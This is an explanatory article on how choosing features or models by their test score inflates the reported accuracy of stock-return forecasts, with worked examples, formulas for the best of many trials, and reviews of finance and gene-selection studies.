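# How choosing features by their test score inflates the reported accuracy of return-prediction models

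## How return-prediction models are scored

A return-prediction model is a statistical rule that uses information available today to forecast what a stock, or a whole stock market, will earn over a coming period, usually a month. Its inputs are called features, or predictors in much of the finance literature, and include the market's dividend yield, the level of interest rates and the size of a firm. Researchers judge a model on data they did not use to fit it, because almost any model looks good on the data it was fitted to.

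Suppose a researcher has ten candidate features and isn't sure which matter. She fits a regression on every combination of them, 1,023 in all, computes each regression's R² (the share of variation explained) on held-out data, and reports the highest. That R² is too high because she used the held-out returns to choose which regression to report, even though she didn't use them to estimate any coefficients. How much too high depends on what the score measures and on how large a score can be without this selection.

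### One index, or thousands of stocks

A forecaster of a market index works with a single series. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, use the standard set-up. They take the monthly return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, subtract the risk-free interest rate, and regress the result on the previous month's value of one feature:

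rₜ = β₀ + β₁xₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here rₜ is the excess return (called the equity premium for the market as a whole), xₜ₋₁ is the feature, and uₜ is the part of the return that the feature doesn't explain. The series has 1,020 months, and more data will become available only as time passes.

With many stocks, the forecaster usually pools every stock in every month and fits one function to all the data. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, do this with 94 characteristics of each firm, the interactions of those characteristics with eight macroeconomic series, and industry labels. A common way to use such forecasts is to rank the stocks each month, buy the top tenth and sell the bottom tenth short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The evaluation period in this study holds about 2.86 million stock-months.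 This sample is much larger than one of 1,020 observations, but it holds less independent information than its size suggests, because stocks move together, as do their characteristics, and the data cover only 420 separate months.

### Training, validation and test data

Forecasters usually fit models on a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and score the final choice once on a test set. They split return data chronologically, because a model trained on data from 2010 and tested on data from 1995 would have information that no investor had in 1995.

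Barendse and Cheng, for example, first fit their models on data from 1957–1974, choose each model's settings by its errors over 1975–1986, and forecast 1987. They then add a year to the fitting sample, move the twelve-year validation window forward a year, choose the settings again, and forecast 1988. They repeat this each year and score the resulting monthly forecasts, which run up to 2021. This method is called walk-forward evaluation. Some forecasters expand the training window in this way, while others keep its length fixed by dropping the oldest data as they add new data. A backtest is any simulation of a forecasting or trading rule on past data, whether or not it is walk-forward.

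The researcher with ten features had no validation set. She made the test set do the validation set's job and then quoted the result as a test score. (Nested validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training period, is one way to avoid this.)

A model's score also depends on the date chosen to separate the training data from the test data. Kolev and Karapandza scored 21 features used to predict the equity premium, trying every split date that left at least 5% of the data on each side. The results varied greatly with the date. For a given feature, some dates gave evidence of predictability and others gave none, so a researcher could support either conclusion by choosing the date.

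### Out-of-sample R²

The most common score compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who ignores the features and always predicts the average past return. In the form that Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, made standard, it is

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − fₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − mₜ)²

where fₜ is the model's forecast for month t, mₜ is the mean of returns up to month t − 1, and the sums run over the test months. Zero means that the model did no better than the historical mean. Unlike the R² of a regression on its own training data, this one can be negative, and for market forecasts it often is.

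An example with four invented months shows how the score behaves. The historical mean is 1% in every month to keep the arithmetic short. One model makes cautious forecasts and the other makes bold ones.

| Month | Return (%) | Historical mean (%) | Cautious forecast (%) | Bold forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
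| Sum of squared errors | | 26 | 25.86 | 30 |
| Out-of-sample R² | | 0 | 0.54% | −15.4% |

The cautious model's forecasts were in the right direction in month 1 and the wrong direction in months 2 and 3, but its score is still slightly positive, at 1 − 25.86/26, or about 0.005. The bold model's forecasts were in the same direction as the cautious model's each month but ten times as large, and its score is 1 − 30/26, or about −0.15.

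Two R² figures can be compared only if they use comparable benchmarks. Campbell and Thompson's benchmark is the average of all returns back to 1871. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), the historical mean covers only the training window, which in some runs is 60 months long. An average of 60 noisy returns is a poor estimate of the true mean. If the true mean never changed, a forecaster who knew only that mean would score about 1/61, or 1.6%, against the 60-month average, which is more than most real features achieve. For stocks and portfolios, some researchers avoid noisy averages by using a forecast of zero as the benchmark. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports both versions for 17 industry portfolios, and the scores are generally lower against the historical mean.

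### The information coefficient and the Sharpe ratio

Practitioners often prefer the plain correlation between forecast and return, which they call the information coefficient:

IC = cov(f, r) / (σ_f σ_r)

where σ_f and σ_r are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the returns. For an index they compute it over months; for many stocks, usually across the stocks within each month, and then they average. In the table above, both models have an information coefficient of about 0.09. Correlation ignores the size of the bets, which is the only thing that separates the two.

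If the forecasts and the benchmark both have the right average, the two scores are related by R² = 2·IC·k − k², where k = σ_f/σ_r is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of returns. R² peaks at IC², when k equals the IC, and turns negative once k exceeds twice the IC. With an IC of 0.07, the best attainable R² is about 0.5%, and a model whose k is above 0.14 will score worse than the historical mean, even though its forecasts contain some real information.

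The Sharpe ratio scores the money instead of the forecast. It is the mean excess return of a trading strategy divided by the standard deviation of its returns:

SR = mean(strategy return) / sd(strategy return)

Researchers convert a monthly Sharpe ratio to an annual one by multiplying by √12. Campbell and Thompson's monthly figure for US stocks since 1871 is 0.108, which is 0.374 annualized. The ratio excludes trading costs unless the researcher first subtracts them from the returns.

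### Why honest values are tiny

Part of the reason is that monthly returns are noisy. In Kolev and Karapandza's data, the equity premium averages 0.62% a month, with a standard deviation of 5.59%. An R² of 0.5% would mean that the predictable part of the return has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. That is large relative to the average, since the expected return would range from roughly 0.2% to 1% in ordinary months, but very small relative to the 5.59% standard deviation. A regression would need around 800 months of data, or some 66 years, for a feature of that strength to have an expected t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for significance. This fits the conventional view, which Nagel (2025) defends in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, that learning anything from such features takes decades of data.

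Campbell and Thompson calculate what an R² is worth to an investor who cares about the mean and variance of returns. Without the forecast, the investor's average excess return is proportional to S², the squared Sharpe ratio of the market. With it, the average is proportional to (S² + R²)/(1 − R²). When both quantities are small, the proportional gain is close to R²/S², so a monthly R² should be compared with the squared monthly Sharpe ratio, which is about 1.2%. Their smoothed earnings-price ratio (ten years of average earnings over the current price) has an out-of-sample R² of only 0.43%, but it raises the investor's average excess return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. For an investor with a moderate risk aversion of three, that adds 1.7 percentage points a year, though part of the gain compensates the investor for taking more risk.

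With an R² of 5%, the same formula gives an average return more than five times as high. If such a forecast were real and widely available, people would trade on it until it stopped working. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with large R² values "too profitable to believe" and suggest that investors should suspect they are spurious. This caution applies to monthly forecasts, because larger R² values are believable over longer horizons.

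### What recent studies report

Most features fail to predict the return of the US market as a whole. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 standard features on data from 1996 to 2019. At a one-month horizon, only the dividend-price ratio beat the historical mean, with an R² of 0.77% or 0.87% depending on the length of the initial training period. The other twelve had a negative R². Newer features have not done much better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables from papers published after 2008 and found that more than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, and that half of the rest did poorly out of sample.

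Some studies report larger values. Feng and colleagues report a monthly R² of up to 5.41% when they combine the forecasts from all 13 features. But that is the best result among several ways of splitting the sample, over a test period of about 150 months, and the gains shrink when they extend the data to the end of 2024. The industry-portfolio study reports an average of 4.1% for its adaptive method over the full test period, but −1.9% during the five months of the 1990 recession and 11.5% during the 2001 recession. Compared with the 1.2% yardstick, figures this large are hard to accept as estimates of what an investor should expect.

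Forecasts for single stocks have an even smaller R² but may be more profitable. Barendse and Cheng's nine models have monthly R²s between 0.07% and 0.33% over 1987–2021, measured against a forecast of zero. The best of them, the shallowest of five neural networks, gives a long-short portfolio with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, against 0.61 for the S&P 500. Such a small R² can produce a high Sharpe ratio because each tenth of the market holds several hundred stocks, so much of the error in the separate forecasts cancels. When they use the same forecasts to time the S&P 500, which allows only one bet a month, none of the nine strategies beats holding the index by a significant margin.

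Even these stock-level figures may overstate how well the method works, because the features come from published research, where someone had already noticed that they worked. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, instead gave their models more than 18,000 signals built mechanically from financial statements. With boosted regression trees (many small decision trees added together), they got a Sharpe ratio of 1.02 when stocks were weighted equally and 0.30 when they were weighted by market value. Gu, Kelly and Xiu, whose 2020 design both studies follow, had reported 1.73 and 0.81 for the same kind of model with a curated list of signals.

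An uninflated monthly R² should therefore be below 1% for the market, where it is often negative, and a few tenths of a percent for single stocks.

### The running example

Suppose the researcher with ten features forecasts the monthly excess return of one index. She has 480 months (40 years) of training data, followed by 240 test months (20 years). Ten candidate features give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets. For each subset, she fits a linear regression once on the training months and computes its out-of-sample R² over the test months against the historical mean. She then keeps the highest R².

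Under the no-predictability null, none of the ten features carries any information about future returns. Campbell and Thompson point out that a useless model scores slightly below zero on average, because it has to estimate coefficients that the historical mean doesn't need. Each useless slope adds roughly 1/480 of the return variance to the squared error, so the expected R² is about −0.2% for a subset with one feature and about −2.1% for the subset with all ten.

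Those are averages, and results over 240 months can differ from them considerably by chance. The correlation between a useless forecast and the return has a standard deviation of about 1/√240, or 0.065, over that period. A useful market forecast with an R² of 0.5% has a correlation of 0.07, so luck typically shifts the correlation by about as much as skill does, even before anyone has selected anything.

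Each candidate model whose score the researcher sees before making her final choice counts as a trial, whether or not she reports it. She has run 1,023 trials. If she changes a setting, refits a subset and looks at the new score, she has run another trial.

Selection optimism is the gap that the choice creates:

selection optimism = reported test score of the selected model − its expected score on new data

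If her winning subset has a reported R² of 2% but would average −1% on fresh months from the same market, the optimism is three percentage points. A researcher who fixes one model in advance and tests it once is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so the errors roughly average out over many such studies. They don't average out when a researcher keeps only the highest of 1,023 scores, because the unlucky draws are discarded.

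## How choosing features by the test score leaks information

### Skill plus luck

In the running example, the test score of any one of the 1,023 regressions would be honest if the researcher had named that regression in advance. Write the test score of model j as

Sⱼ = μⱼ + εⱼ

Here μⱼ is the model's skill, the average score it would get over many 240-month periods from the same market with its coefficients fixed. εⱼ is luck, the part of the score due to whatever was peculiar to her 240 months. For a model chosen before seeing any test scores, εⱼ averages zero over such periods.

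The formula for the out-of-sample R² shows where the luck comes from. Let dₜ = fₜ − mₜ be the gap between the model's forecast and the historical mean. The amount by which the model reduces the sum of squared errors is

Σ(rₜ − mₜ)² − Σ(rₜ − fₜ)² = 2Σdₜ(rₜ − mₜ) − Σdₜ²

and dividing this by Σ(rₜ − mₜ)² gives the R². The last term is a penalty for departing from the mean, and it is the same whether the departures turn out well or badly. In the term before it, each return contains a surprise, uₜ, that nobody could have forecast, so the score includes 2Σdₜuₜ. A model is lucky if it forecast above-average returns in months that happened to bring good surprises. Fitting the coefficients on training data makes this sum zero on average, but not in the particular 240 months at hand.

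Now she keeps the highest score. Call the winner J, and let b be the model with the most skill. The winner's score is at least as high as b's, because it is the maximum, so averaging over possible test periods gives

E[S_J] ≥ E[S_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_J]

On average, the reported score is at least as high as the skill of the best available model, which is at least as high as the skill of the chosen model. The average gap between the reported score and the chosen model's skill is the selection optimism, and it equals the chosen model's average luck. It is zero only if the most skilful model would win in every possible test period.

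Even two candidates are enough to matter. Suppose she compares two regressions, each with one useless feature. Each has an expected R² of −0.2%, and luck with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The higher of the two scores averages about +0.1%. On new months the winner would average −0.2% again, so one choice between two worthless models has, on average, produced a forecast that seems to beat the historical mean. (The next section gives formulas for larger searches.)

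Choosing the model with the higher test score inflates the reported R² even when one of the models has real predictive power. Suppose one of the two models has a true R² of 0.5%, which is good for a market forecast, and the other is useless. The useless one still scores higher about a quarter of the time. The chosen model's reported R² averages 0.67%, while its true R² averages 0.32%. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) explains that selection tends to keep the cases in which the estimation error happened to point the same way as the signal.

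### Searching subsets by test score

An exhaustive search ranks every subset of features by its test R². This is slow with more than twenty or so features, so researchers often use a stepwise search instead. Forward selection tries each feature alone, keeps the one with the best score, then tries adding each remaining feature to it, and repeats. With ten features this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 regressions, compared with 1,023 for an exhaustive search. But each regression is more likely to get a high test score by chance, because each step starts from a model whose score chance has already raised and adds the feature that best fits the remaining errors on the test data.

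Okser, Pahikkala and Aittokallio (2013) show this effect in *Genetic variants and their interactions in disease risk prediction*. They ran forward selection on genetic data from people with high blood pressure and from healthy controls. They scored each candidate by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, fits the model on the rest, and averages the errors on the held-out parts. That error kept falling as the search added variants, but accuracy on data not used in the search levelled off after about ten. The two curves use different measures, so the gap between them isn't meaningful, but their shapes show that adding more variants after that point improved the cross-validation score without improving accuracy on the unused data.

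Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the gap in two cancer data sets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukemia samples and 7,129 genes. Other groups had reported nearly perfect diagnoses from a handful of genes in both data sets. Ambroise and McLachlan added genes one at a time to a linear classifier, choosing each by its cross-validated error. With three genes, that error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukemia data. When they repeated the gene selection from the start each time they held out a tenth of the samples, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%. Even these errors may be slightly low, because the researchers had first used all the samples to cut each list to 400 genes.

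They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples at random, so that no gene could carry information about them, and let a second procedure discard genes step by step. Over 20 shuffles, the cross-validated error of the resulting classifier averaged close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection for each held-out part, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%. This is about right, since guessing in proportion to the class sizes would be wrong 46% of the time.

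### A correlation screen before the split

A researcher with thousands of candidate features can't try many subsets, so she may first discard the features weakly correlated with the return. If she does this on the full sample and splits the data afterwards, the test returns influence which features she keeps before she fits a model.

The standard textbook demonstration uses pure noise. It has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 features drawn at random without regard to class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. Feature selection keeps the 100 features most correlated with the class across all 50 samples. Cross-validation then estimates the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses those 100 features to give each new sample the class of the most similar known one. Over 50 simulations, the estimated error rate averages 3%.

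Chance correlations this large are common with so few samples. The correlation between a useless feature and the class has a standard deviation of about 0.14 over 50 samples, so the top 100 out of 5,000 features will have correlations of around 0.3 or more. A correlation over the whole sample tends to appear in each part of it too. When the features are chosen using all 50 samples, their average correlation with the class is 0.28 in ten samples held out at random, as in cross-validation. If the screen uses only the other 40 samples, the average in the held-out ten is about zero.

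A market index gives much longer series and usually far fewer candidates, so a gap as large as 3% against 50% should not occur there. But the values measured without leakage are also tiny. Suppose the researcher in the running example screens a longer list of useless features on all 720 months, training and test together. About one in 140 will have a correlation of at least 0.10, positive or negative, with the next month's return. If she keeps a feature with a correlation of exactly 0.10, its expected correlation in the test months is also 0.10. The training and test correlations will have the same sign about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for an unscreened feature. So even if she fits the regression only on the training months, the slope nearly always has the right sign for the test months. The regression's expected test R² is about 0.65%, more than the 0.43% that Campbell and Thompson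 found for the smoothed earnings-price ratio.

Screening features on the training data alone fixes the test score, but the model will still be overconfident about its forecasts. Li (2007), in *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features*, points out that such a screen makes the response look more predictable than it is, and that this gets worse with more candidate features, particularly when few of them are useful. An untouched test set will reveal the overconfidence, whereas a test set that was included in the screen has the same bias as the training set.

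### Ranking features by importance on the test data

Random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, come with a measure of how much each feature contributed to the fit. Researchers often use it to rank features and keep the top few. If they compute the ranking on test data, it depends on the test returns, even if nobody has looked at any candidate's test score.

Huang, Capretz and Ho (2022), in *Machine Learning for Stock Prediction Based on Fundamental Analysis*, may have used the test data to choose features. They forecast the quarterly returns of 70 large US stocks relative to the Dow Jones index, using 21 features taken mostly from company accounts. They split the data chronologically, with 18 quarters for testing. They then used a random forest to reduce the 21 features to six. They write in the methods section that the forest was "applied on the training data of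 all stocks", but in the results section that it was "applied on the test data of all stocks". A reader can't tell which description is the mistake.

The results also don't show whether choosing the features leaked information. Huang and colleagues score a portfolio by dividing its average relative return by the standard deviation. With six features instead of 21, the score of the neural network's portfolio rose from 0.202 to 0.274, and that of a second network, built from fuzzy if-then rules, rose from 0.111 to 0.159. The random forest's score fell from 0.414 to 0.310. The two gains could come from a leak, from legitimately removing noisy features from models with too many parameters, or from chance. The neural network's average return rose from 0.83% to 0.99% a quarter, but over 18 quarters each average has a standard error of nearly one percentage point.

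A later step in the same paper is less ambiguous. After seeing these test results, Huang and colleagues combined the three models, using the short feature list for the two networks it had helped and the full list for the random forest it had hurt. They then tried two voting rules on the same 18 quarters. Buying a stock only when all three models favoured it returned 5.11% a quarter over the index, or 137% compounded, while a two-out-of-three vote returned 28%. To their credit, they report both rules, but their conclusion features the better one. Choosing the combination this way probably inflated the return moderately, because picking the best of the 16 possible combinations of feature lists and voting rules would typically add less than two standard errors of luck, and 5.11% is about 3.2 standard errors above zero. Some of the result may therefore be real, or may come from a different fault,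 but the same 18 quarters helped to choose the combination, so they can't show how much.

### Revising the list by hand

Choosing the ensemble after seeing the scores was a human decision, and people can leak test information as effectively as a search algorithm. Milosevic (2016) openly describes such a process in *Equity forecast*. He wanted to predict whether a stock would rise by at least 10% over a year, and started with 28 features and eight algorithms. The best algorithm, a random forest, had a cross-validated F-score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 75.1%. He then removed features by hand, checking whether the score went up or down, until he had the best score with the fewest features. The 11 remaining features gave a score of 76.5%, which is the figure in the abstract.

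Milosevic doesn't say how many versions he tried, so nobody can work out how much of the 1.4-point gain to expect from luck. With 4,538 rows, a score near 75% has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so a gain of this size is unremarkable after a few dozen tries. The other algorithms offer a weak check. If the 17 discarded features had been uninformative, most methods should have done as well or better without them. Four of the eight improved, one stayed level and three got worse, which suggests that the remaining features suited the random forest on these data more than they captured what matters for stocks in general.

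A manual search for features is harder to correct for than an automatic one because it leaves no record. The researcher may drop a feature because a chart of test-period returns looked odd, or add one because a colleague's model did well over the same years. Each decision passes some information from the test returns to the feature list, yet she may sincerely remember testing only one model.

### The search path and the subset size

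These routes differ in how much the test data can influence the choice of features. In *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, Lai, Reinders and colleagues (2006) distinguish two cases that look alike in a published table. Most selection methods first build a search path, which is a series of candidate subsets such as the best single feature, the best two, the best three and so on. Then they choose one of those subsets.

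The more severe bias arises when a researcher builds the path on all the data, including the validation samples, and then cross-validates each subset along it. The validation returns have already influenced the order of the features, so every subset's score is inflated, even if the researcher fixed its size beforehand. Ambroise and McLachlan found this bias in the gene studies, and the full-sample correlation screen has it too.

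The bias is milder when the researcher builds the sequence of feature subsets on training data only, uses the validation data to pick the subset size, and reports the best validation score. Each subset's score is then a fair estimate by itself, and the bias comes only from picking the highest. In the running example, she could rank the ten features by their training correlations and use the test R² to choose how many to keep. She would then compare ten subsets instead of 1,023. Neighbouring subsets also differ by only one feature, so their scores have mostly the same chance errors, and picking the highest inflates the result less.

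Lai and colleagues counted nine published gene studies with the first bias and three with the second. They then compared selection methods on seven cancer data sets, using a procedure that avoids both. Ranking genes one at a time did better on five of the seven than searching for good combinations of genes, which earlier studies had favoured. Lai and colleagues think the samples were too small for the search methods to find real combinations. Those methods had probably also looked better before because a leak inflates the score more when the search is larger. If so, the leak distorts the ranking of methods as well as their scores.

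Choosing an algorithm by its test score can create the same bias. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* compares ten classification methods on gene data. It separately considers the optimism caused by picking the best settings and by picking the best method, and describes the effect of picking the best method as drastic.

### Future information inside a feature

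Researchers often use "leakage" for a different fault as well, in which a feature contains information that investors didn't have at the time. A researcher might attach a company's quarterly earnings to the last day of the quarter, although the company published them weeks later. Nikolopoulos lists less obvious versions, such as scaling a feature by its average over the full sample, or studying only the firms that survived to the end of the sample. He reserves the word "leakage" for these timing errors and calls choosing features by their test score "selection bias", whereas Lai and colleagues use "information leak" for cases where researchers select genes with the help of validation data.

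In the running example, the reported score is too high even if every feature value was public on its date. Checking the dates won't find the error, because it comes from how she chose the features. Selection luck doesn't carry over to a fresh test period, so the score falls back to the model's true skill. A misdated feature, by contrast, will keep scoring well in every new backtest that has the same dating error, and will fail only when someone trades on it.

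The faults can also compound, because a candidate that contains future information has a large and consistent advantage, and a search over many candidates will tend to find it. Both stock studies above have both faults. Huang and colleagues took their stocks from the S&P 100 as it stood in December 2018, after their test period had ended. Milosevic assigned rows to training and testing without regard to date, and acknowledges that this may let later information into the forecasts. This probably affects his 76.5% more than the choice of features does.

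### When selection does no harm

Choosing the model with the highest test score is often sensible. In the two-model example above, it finds the one with real skill about three times out of four. The mistake is to quote the winning score as an estimate of future performance, and scoring the winner on fresh data avoids it. Nikolopoulos states the condition formally. The whole selection must depend only on earlier data, and the evaluation data must play no part in it. The winner is then a single fixed model by the time of the evaluation, and the luck in its new score averages zero, however many models it was chosen from.

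*Optimal feature selection for firewall log analysis using Machine learning* (2026) searched for feature subsets on a validation set, refitted the classifiers, and scored each once on a separate test set. The test accuracy of every selected subset was within 0.12 percentage points of its validation score, so the search had barely inflated the validation scores. This is plausible because the raw test set had 13,107 records, enough to keep chance variation in accuracy below half a percentage point. A forecaster with 240 months of noisy returns has too little data to limit chance this way, and one forecasting a monthly index would have to wait 20 years for a new test set of the same length.

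Selection is also harmless, or nearly so, when it ignores returns. A researcher can drop features with many missing months, keep the ones that vary most, or remove one of two near-duplicates without favouring features that happened to predict returns well in the test period. She should still base these choices on the training months, since full-sample statistics contain future values of the features. A list copied from published papers doesn't meet this condition if the features were chosen using returns from the years in her test period.

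## How large the inflation is for the best of many models

The inflation in the best score depends on how much a useless model's score varies by chance and on how many scores the researcher chooses from.

### The score of one useless model

Take a regression with k useless features, each with mean zero and unit variance and uncorrelated with the others. The researcher fits it on m training months and scores it over n test months. The true slopes are zero, but the estimates aren't. If monthly returns have standard deviation σ, the slope for feature i comes out as

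bᵢ = σuᵢ/√m

where uᵢ is a standard normal variable that measures the feature's chance correlation with returns in the training months. The feature also has a chance correlation with returns in the test months, measured by a second standard normal variable, vᵢ. Substituting both into the earlier formula for the reduction in squared errors, and dividing by nσ², gives

R² ≈ Σᵢ (2uᵢvᵢ/√(mn) − uᵢ²/m)

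The first term is positive when a feature's chance correlation has the same sign in both periods, and it averages zero. The second term is the cost of betting on a slope that isn't there, which averages 1/m per feature. The score of a model with k useless features therefore has

mean ≈ −k/m  and  standard deviation ≈ 2√(k/(mn))

With three features, 480 training months and 240 test months, the mean is −0.6% and the standard deviation is 1.0%. About 29% of such models beat the historical mean in the test months.

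This standard deviation covers only the first term. The second term also varies between training samples, which adds 2k/m² to the variance and raises the standard deviation to 1.1%. A model with badly wrong slopes will have the same slopes on new data, so this extra variation isn't luck in the sense used here.

Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, derives the same distribution for a broad class of models and ways of fitting them. He also shows that overfitting lowers a model's expected test R² by as much as it raises the training R². A useless feature with a training R² of 0.5% has an expected test R² of −0.5%. The reduction is smaller if the researcher refits the model every month as new data arrive. Hansen's approximation for that case gives an average reduction of 0.17 percentage points per feature in the running example, compared with 0.21 when she fits the model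 once.

Under the null, the best forecast doesn't use the features. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* proves a version of this for ridge regression, which shrinks slopes towards zero: the best amount of shrinkage is infinite. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) derives a standard error for a single model's score and checks it by simulation, but this standard error doesn't account for a researcher having picked that model from a thousand.

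### The best of N independent models

Suppose N scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The highest of them averages

E[best] ≈ μ + s·K(N)

where K(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. A simple upper bound on it is √(2 ln N). To derive this, call the largest draw M. For any t > 0, e^(tM) is no larger than the sum of e^(tX) over all N draws, and that sum has expectation N·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln N). The argument doesn't use independence, so the bound also holds for correlated scores.

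The bound is too high for most practical purposes. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the approximation that finance researchers now generally use:

K(N) ≈ (1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, e is 2.718 and γ is 0.577, the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The first quantile is the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. The largest draw is usually somewhat higher, by an amount determined by the distance between the two quantiles.

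The table applies K(N) to independent three-feature regressions in the running example and to the annual Sharpe ratios of useless strategies over the same 20 test years.

| Independent trials | √(2 ln N) | K(N) | Average best R² | Average best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.57 | 1.0% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.53 | 2.0% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.26 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 3.3% | 0.86 |

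The best of 1,000 models has an average R² of −0.6% + 3.26 × 1.0%, or about 2.7%. This is slightly too low, because the scores contain products of normal variables, which give them a fatter upper tail than a normal distribution. Correcting for this raises the average to about 2.9%. Either figure is several times the R² of a market forecast that was not selected by its test score.

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) notes that a Sharpe ratio is a rescaled t-statistic, so the same formula gives the Sharpe ratios. Over y years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a useless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, so the best of N such strategies has an average Sharpe ratio of about K(N)/√y. The best of 1,000 useless strategies would therefore beat the Sharpe ratio of 0.61 that Barendse and Cheng report for the S&P 500.

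Bailey and colleagues turn this into a minimum backtest length. With five years of data, the best of 45 independent useless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. The chance that the best of the 45 exceeds 1 is about 44%, so their statement that a researcher who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a strategy that good is too strong.

Nikolopoulos checked the growth rate by simulation. He generated 2,520 days of returns with no predictability and tested between one and 1,000 independent strategies on them. He picked the strategy with the largest t-statistic in absolute value, since a reliably losing strategy can be reversed, and then measured its t-statistic on later data that he had not used to choose it. He repeated this 1,000 times for each number of strategies.

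| Strategies tried | Winner "significant" at 5% | Winner's average t-statistic | Same strategy on later data | Gap | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 1.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 40.2% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 2.52 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2.79 | 0.82 | 1.97 | 2.60 |
| 200 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.81 | 2.19 | 2.88 |
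| 500 | 100% | 3.28 | 0.83 | 2.45 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3.48 | 0.80 | 2.68 | 3.33 |

The winner's t-statistic grows roughly in proportion to √(log N), where N is the number of strategies tried, so it rises fastest when N is small. Going from one strategy to ten adds 1.1, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7. On later data, the winner's absolute t-statistic averages near 0.80, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, however large the search was. Fat tails and changing volatility made almost no difference. With 200 strategies, the winner's average t-statistic was between 2.97 and 3.02 in every variant tested.

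The inflation factor is the winner's t-statistic divided by its t-statistic on later data. Nikolopoulos sets a floor of 0.5 on the denominator to keep the ratio from becoming extremely large. For 1,000 strategies, he reports a median of 3.33 in his table but 5.12 in his text, where he calls it "roughly a factor of five". The table leaves out simulations in which the later t-statistic was below 0.5. Including them would be expected to give a median close to 5.12, so the figure in the text probably covers all the simulations. The factor also depends on the floor, and he recommends using the gap to compare studies.

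### Why the 1,023 subsets are not independent

A thousand independent three-feature models would need 3,000 separate features, but the researcher in the running example has only ten, so her subsets reuse them. If two subsets share four of their five features, chance will affect their test scores in similar ways.

Each feature adds its own term, 2uv/√(mn) − u²/m, to R², whatever else is in the regression, so the best subset consists of the features with positive terms. A useless feature's term is positive about 39% of the time, so with ten useless features the best subset contains about four. Counting negative terms as zero, the average term is 0.11 percentage points. The best R² is therefore about 1.1% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

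On new data the winning subset would have an average R² of −0.6%, because the errors in its slopes would remain without the luck that raised its test score. The selection optimism is therefore about 1.7 percentage points. The reported 1.1% is well below the 2.7% for 1,000 independent models, but still more than twice the R² of a good market forecast.

With 20 useless features the average best R² would be about 2.1%, double the figure for ten. This looks inconsistent with the slow growth of K(N), since the number of subsets has gone from a thousand to a million and K has risen by only half. But a longer list also lets the winning subset contain more features, and the scores of larger subsets vary more. (The next main section looks at what happens when a researcher combines several selected signals.)

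These figures assume that the features are uncorrelated in both periods and few relative to the number of months, and that return volatility is constant. They also assume that she fits each regression once and that the historical mean is close to the true mean. Real predictors break several of these assumptions. For example, valuation ratios such as the dividend yield and the earnings-price ratio move together and change slowly. Near-duplicates lower the inflation because they give her fewer distinct features to choose from, but for most real lists of features she would have to simulate the search to find how large the inflation is.

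In simulations by Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, searching over many models was much less likely to produce a falsely good score on test data than on training data. They searched every combination of exactly k useless features from a longer list, with 50 observations for fitting and 50 for testing. They counted how often the best model beat the no-feature benchmark by more than a hurdle, set so that a single model had a 5% chance of clearing it on its own training data. With 25 features to choose from, the best model cleared the hurdle on its training data more than 70% of the time. On test data, the best four-feature model did not reach even a 5% chance until the list had 20 features, which gives 4,845 models. Estimating slopes for useless features lowers the test score, which offsets the gain from a good deal of searching.

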